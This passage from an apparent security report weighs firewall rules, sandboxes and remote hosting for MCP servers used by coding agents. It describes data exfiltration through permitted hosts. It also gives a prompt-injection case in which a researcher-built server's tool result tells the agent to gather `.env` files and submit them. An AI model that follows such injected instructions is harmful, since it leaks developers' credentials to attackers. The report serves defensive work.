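| Add the contents of a `.env` file to that question | Continues, unless a file rule keeps the server from reading the file |
| Log in to the API with the author's account and save data there | Continues, if the API stores what its users send |
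| Return the contents of a file as a tool result | Continues, because the client passes the result to the model |

The rule is worth having because it stops the simplest way to steal data and catches unannounced connections. But it checks only the destination, so a hostile server can still send data through a permitted service. How much this matters depends on whether the server's author can read what reaches that service (Section 6). That is hard with a public documentation API but easy with GitHub, cloud storage or an email service, as with `postmark-mcp` (Section 7).

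Limiting which files a server can read makes up for some of the gaps in network restrictions. VS Code's sandbox can block reads from listed paths but can't limit a server to an approved list, so the developer has to think of every sensitive file in advance. AgentBound gives a server access only to the files the user grants, which is safer for a documentation server that needs none.

VS Code's automatic approvals matter most for the fourth row. Without the sandbox, the developer might have seen the host name in the approval prompt and refused the call. With the sandbox on, VS Code approves the call without a prompt, and the question, including the host name, goes to the permitted domain. The sandbox doesn't replace the developer's check on what the model sends out. For a server that forwards its arguments to an outside API, a developer may reasonably prefer to use a separate container and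 keep the prompts.

Domain lists are also easy to get wrong. An entry for `packages.contoso.corp` covers every subdomain in Copilot's firewall but only that exact host in Codex, where subdomains need a pattern with an asterisk. OpenAI points out that a destination permitted by domain rules isn't necessarily trustworthy.

### The same rule for a remote server

If the developer uses the hosted version of the documentation server instead, the agent's client opens one connection, to `mcp.docs.example`. If the firewall blocks that host, the server doesn't work. If it allows the host, every argument of every call goes through, including a private file that a hijacked agent has copied into a question. A firewall rule can limit a local server to the API its tool needs, but the developer's firewall can't control which hosts a remote server contacts, because that server's code runs on the operator's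 machines.

Finer address rules don't help much either. Copilot's firewall can restrict a host to one path, which is useful for a package registry with a folder for each project. But Streamable HTTP sends every message to the same address, so on GitHub's hosted server, a path rule can't distinguish reading a private issue from posting its text in a public comment. The July 2026 headers let a gateway distinguish the tools, but only a gateway that reads the arguments could detect the host name in the question.

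When the model provider opens the connection, the company can't block the host at its own firewall. It can still limit the agent to selected tools (Section 4). That would block any tool the documentation server's operator adds later, but it wouldn't restrict what the model writes into `search_docs`.

OpenAI (2026) describes restricting Codex for its own staff with a network policy that permits known domains, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text publicly. OpenAI also logs prompts, tool results and MCP server use, and its security team uses those logs to investigate alerts. For remote servers, the logs are a sensible complement to the network policy because they can show what the agent sent, although the server's operator already has the data by then.

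### Should untrusted servers run remotely?

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, mention a hybrid arrangement in which trusted servers run locally and untrusted ones run remotely. They work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell compliance, MCP and security products, so they have some interest in central control. The idea sounds backwards at first, since it seems to send data to the least trusted party. But by "remote" they mean a container on infrastructure that the company manages, not a service that the server's author hosts. Who can limit the code's outgoing connections depends on which of the two it is:

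| Where the untrusted code runs | Developer's files it can open | Who can limit its outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|
| On the laptop, without a sandbox | Nearly all | The developer, who hasn't done so |
| On the laptop, in a container | Those the developer grants | The developer |
| On the company's infrastructure | None, though the client may send their contents | The company |
| On its author's own servers | None, though the client may send their contents | Only the author |

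A malicious package in the company's container can't read the SSH keys or shell settings on the developer's laptop. Whether it can reach internal databases depends on how the company sets up its network. Errico and colleagues recommend giving these containers no host credentials and limiting them to a short list of permitted hosts. They also recommend a private registry with pinned versions and a review of every update. This setup would keep most of the advantages of a local package.

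It does not protect the arguments. The same paper shows why with a remote server that the researchers built, which has one tool that returns library documentation and another that accepts feedback. When the agent sends feedback, the server returns a message saying that the company's IT department requires more details, with a request to collect the contents of the agent's `.env` files and connection settings and submit them through the same tool. The agent reads the files with its other tools, so the server never accesses the developer's disk. If the server ran in the company's container, a strict list of hosts might keep the stolen data from going any further, but if it ran on its author's own servers, the author would already have the data.

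Moving a server off the laptop can also make the agent send more data. A code-checking tool can open the files directly when it runs locally, but in a remote container it needs a copy, and the simplest way to provide one is in the tool call's arguments. For such tools, a container on the laptop with access to one folder and no network is a better choice.

Errico and colleagues acknowledge that a gateway in front of centrally hosted servers adds delay, needs staff to run it, and can become a single point of failure. Their goal is a delay too small to notice, but they don't present measurements. If the servers need credentials for outside services, central hosting also puts many employees' tokens in one place, which is what made the Smithery flaw so serious (Section 4).

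Trusted servers also need limits. Anthropic is a reputable company, but a hijacked agent could still use its reference Git server to read private keys (Section 6). Errico and colleagues require a container for every MCP server, even the trusted ones that stay on the laptop.
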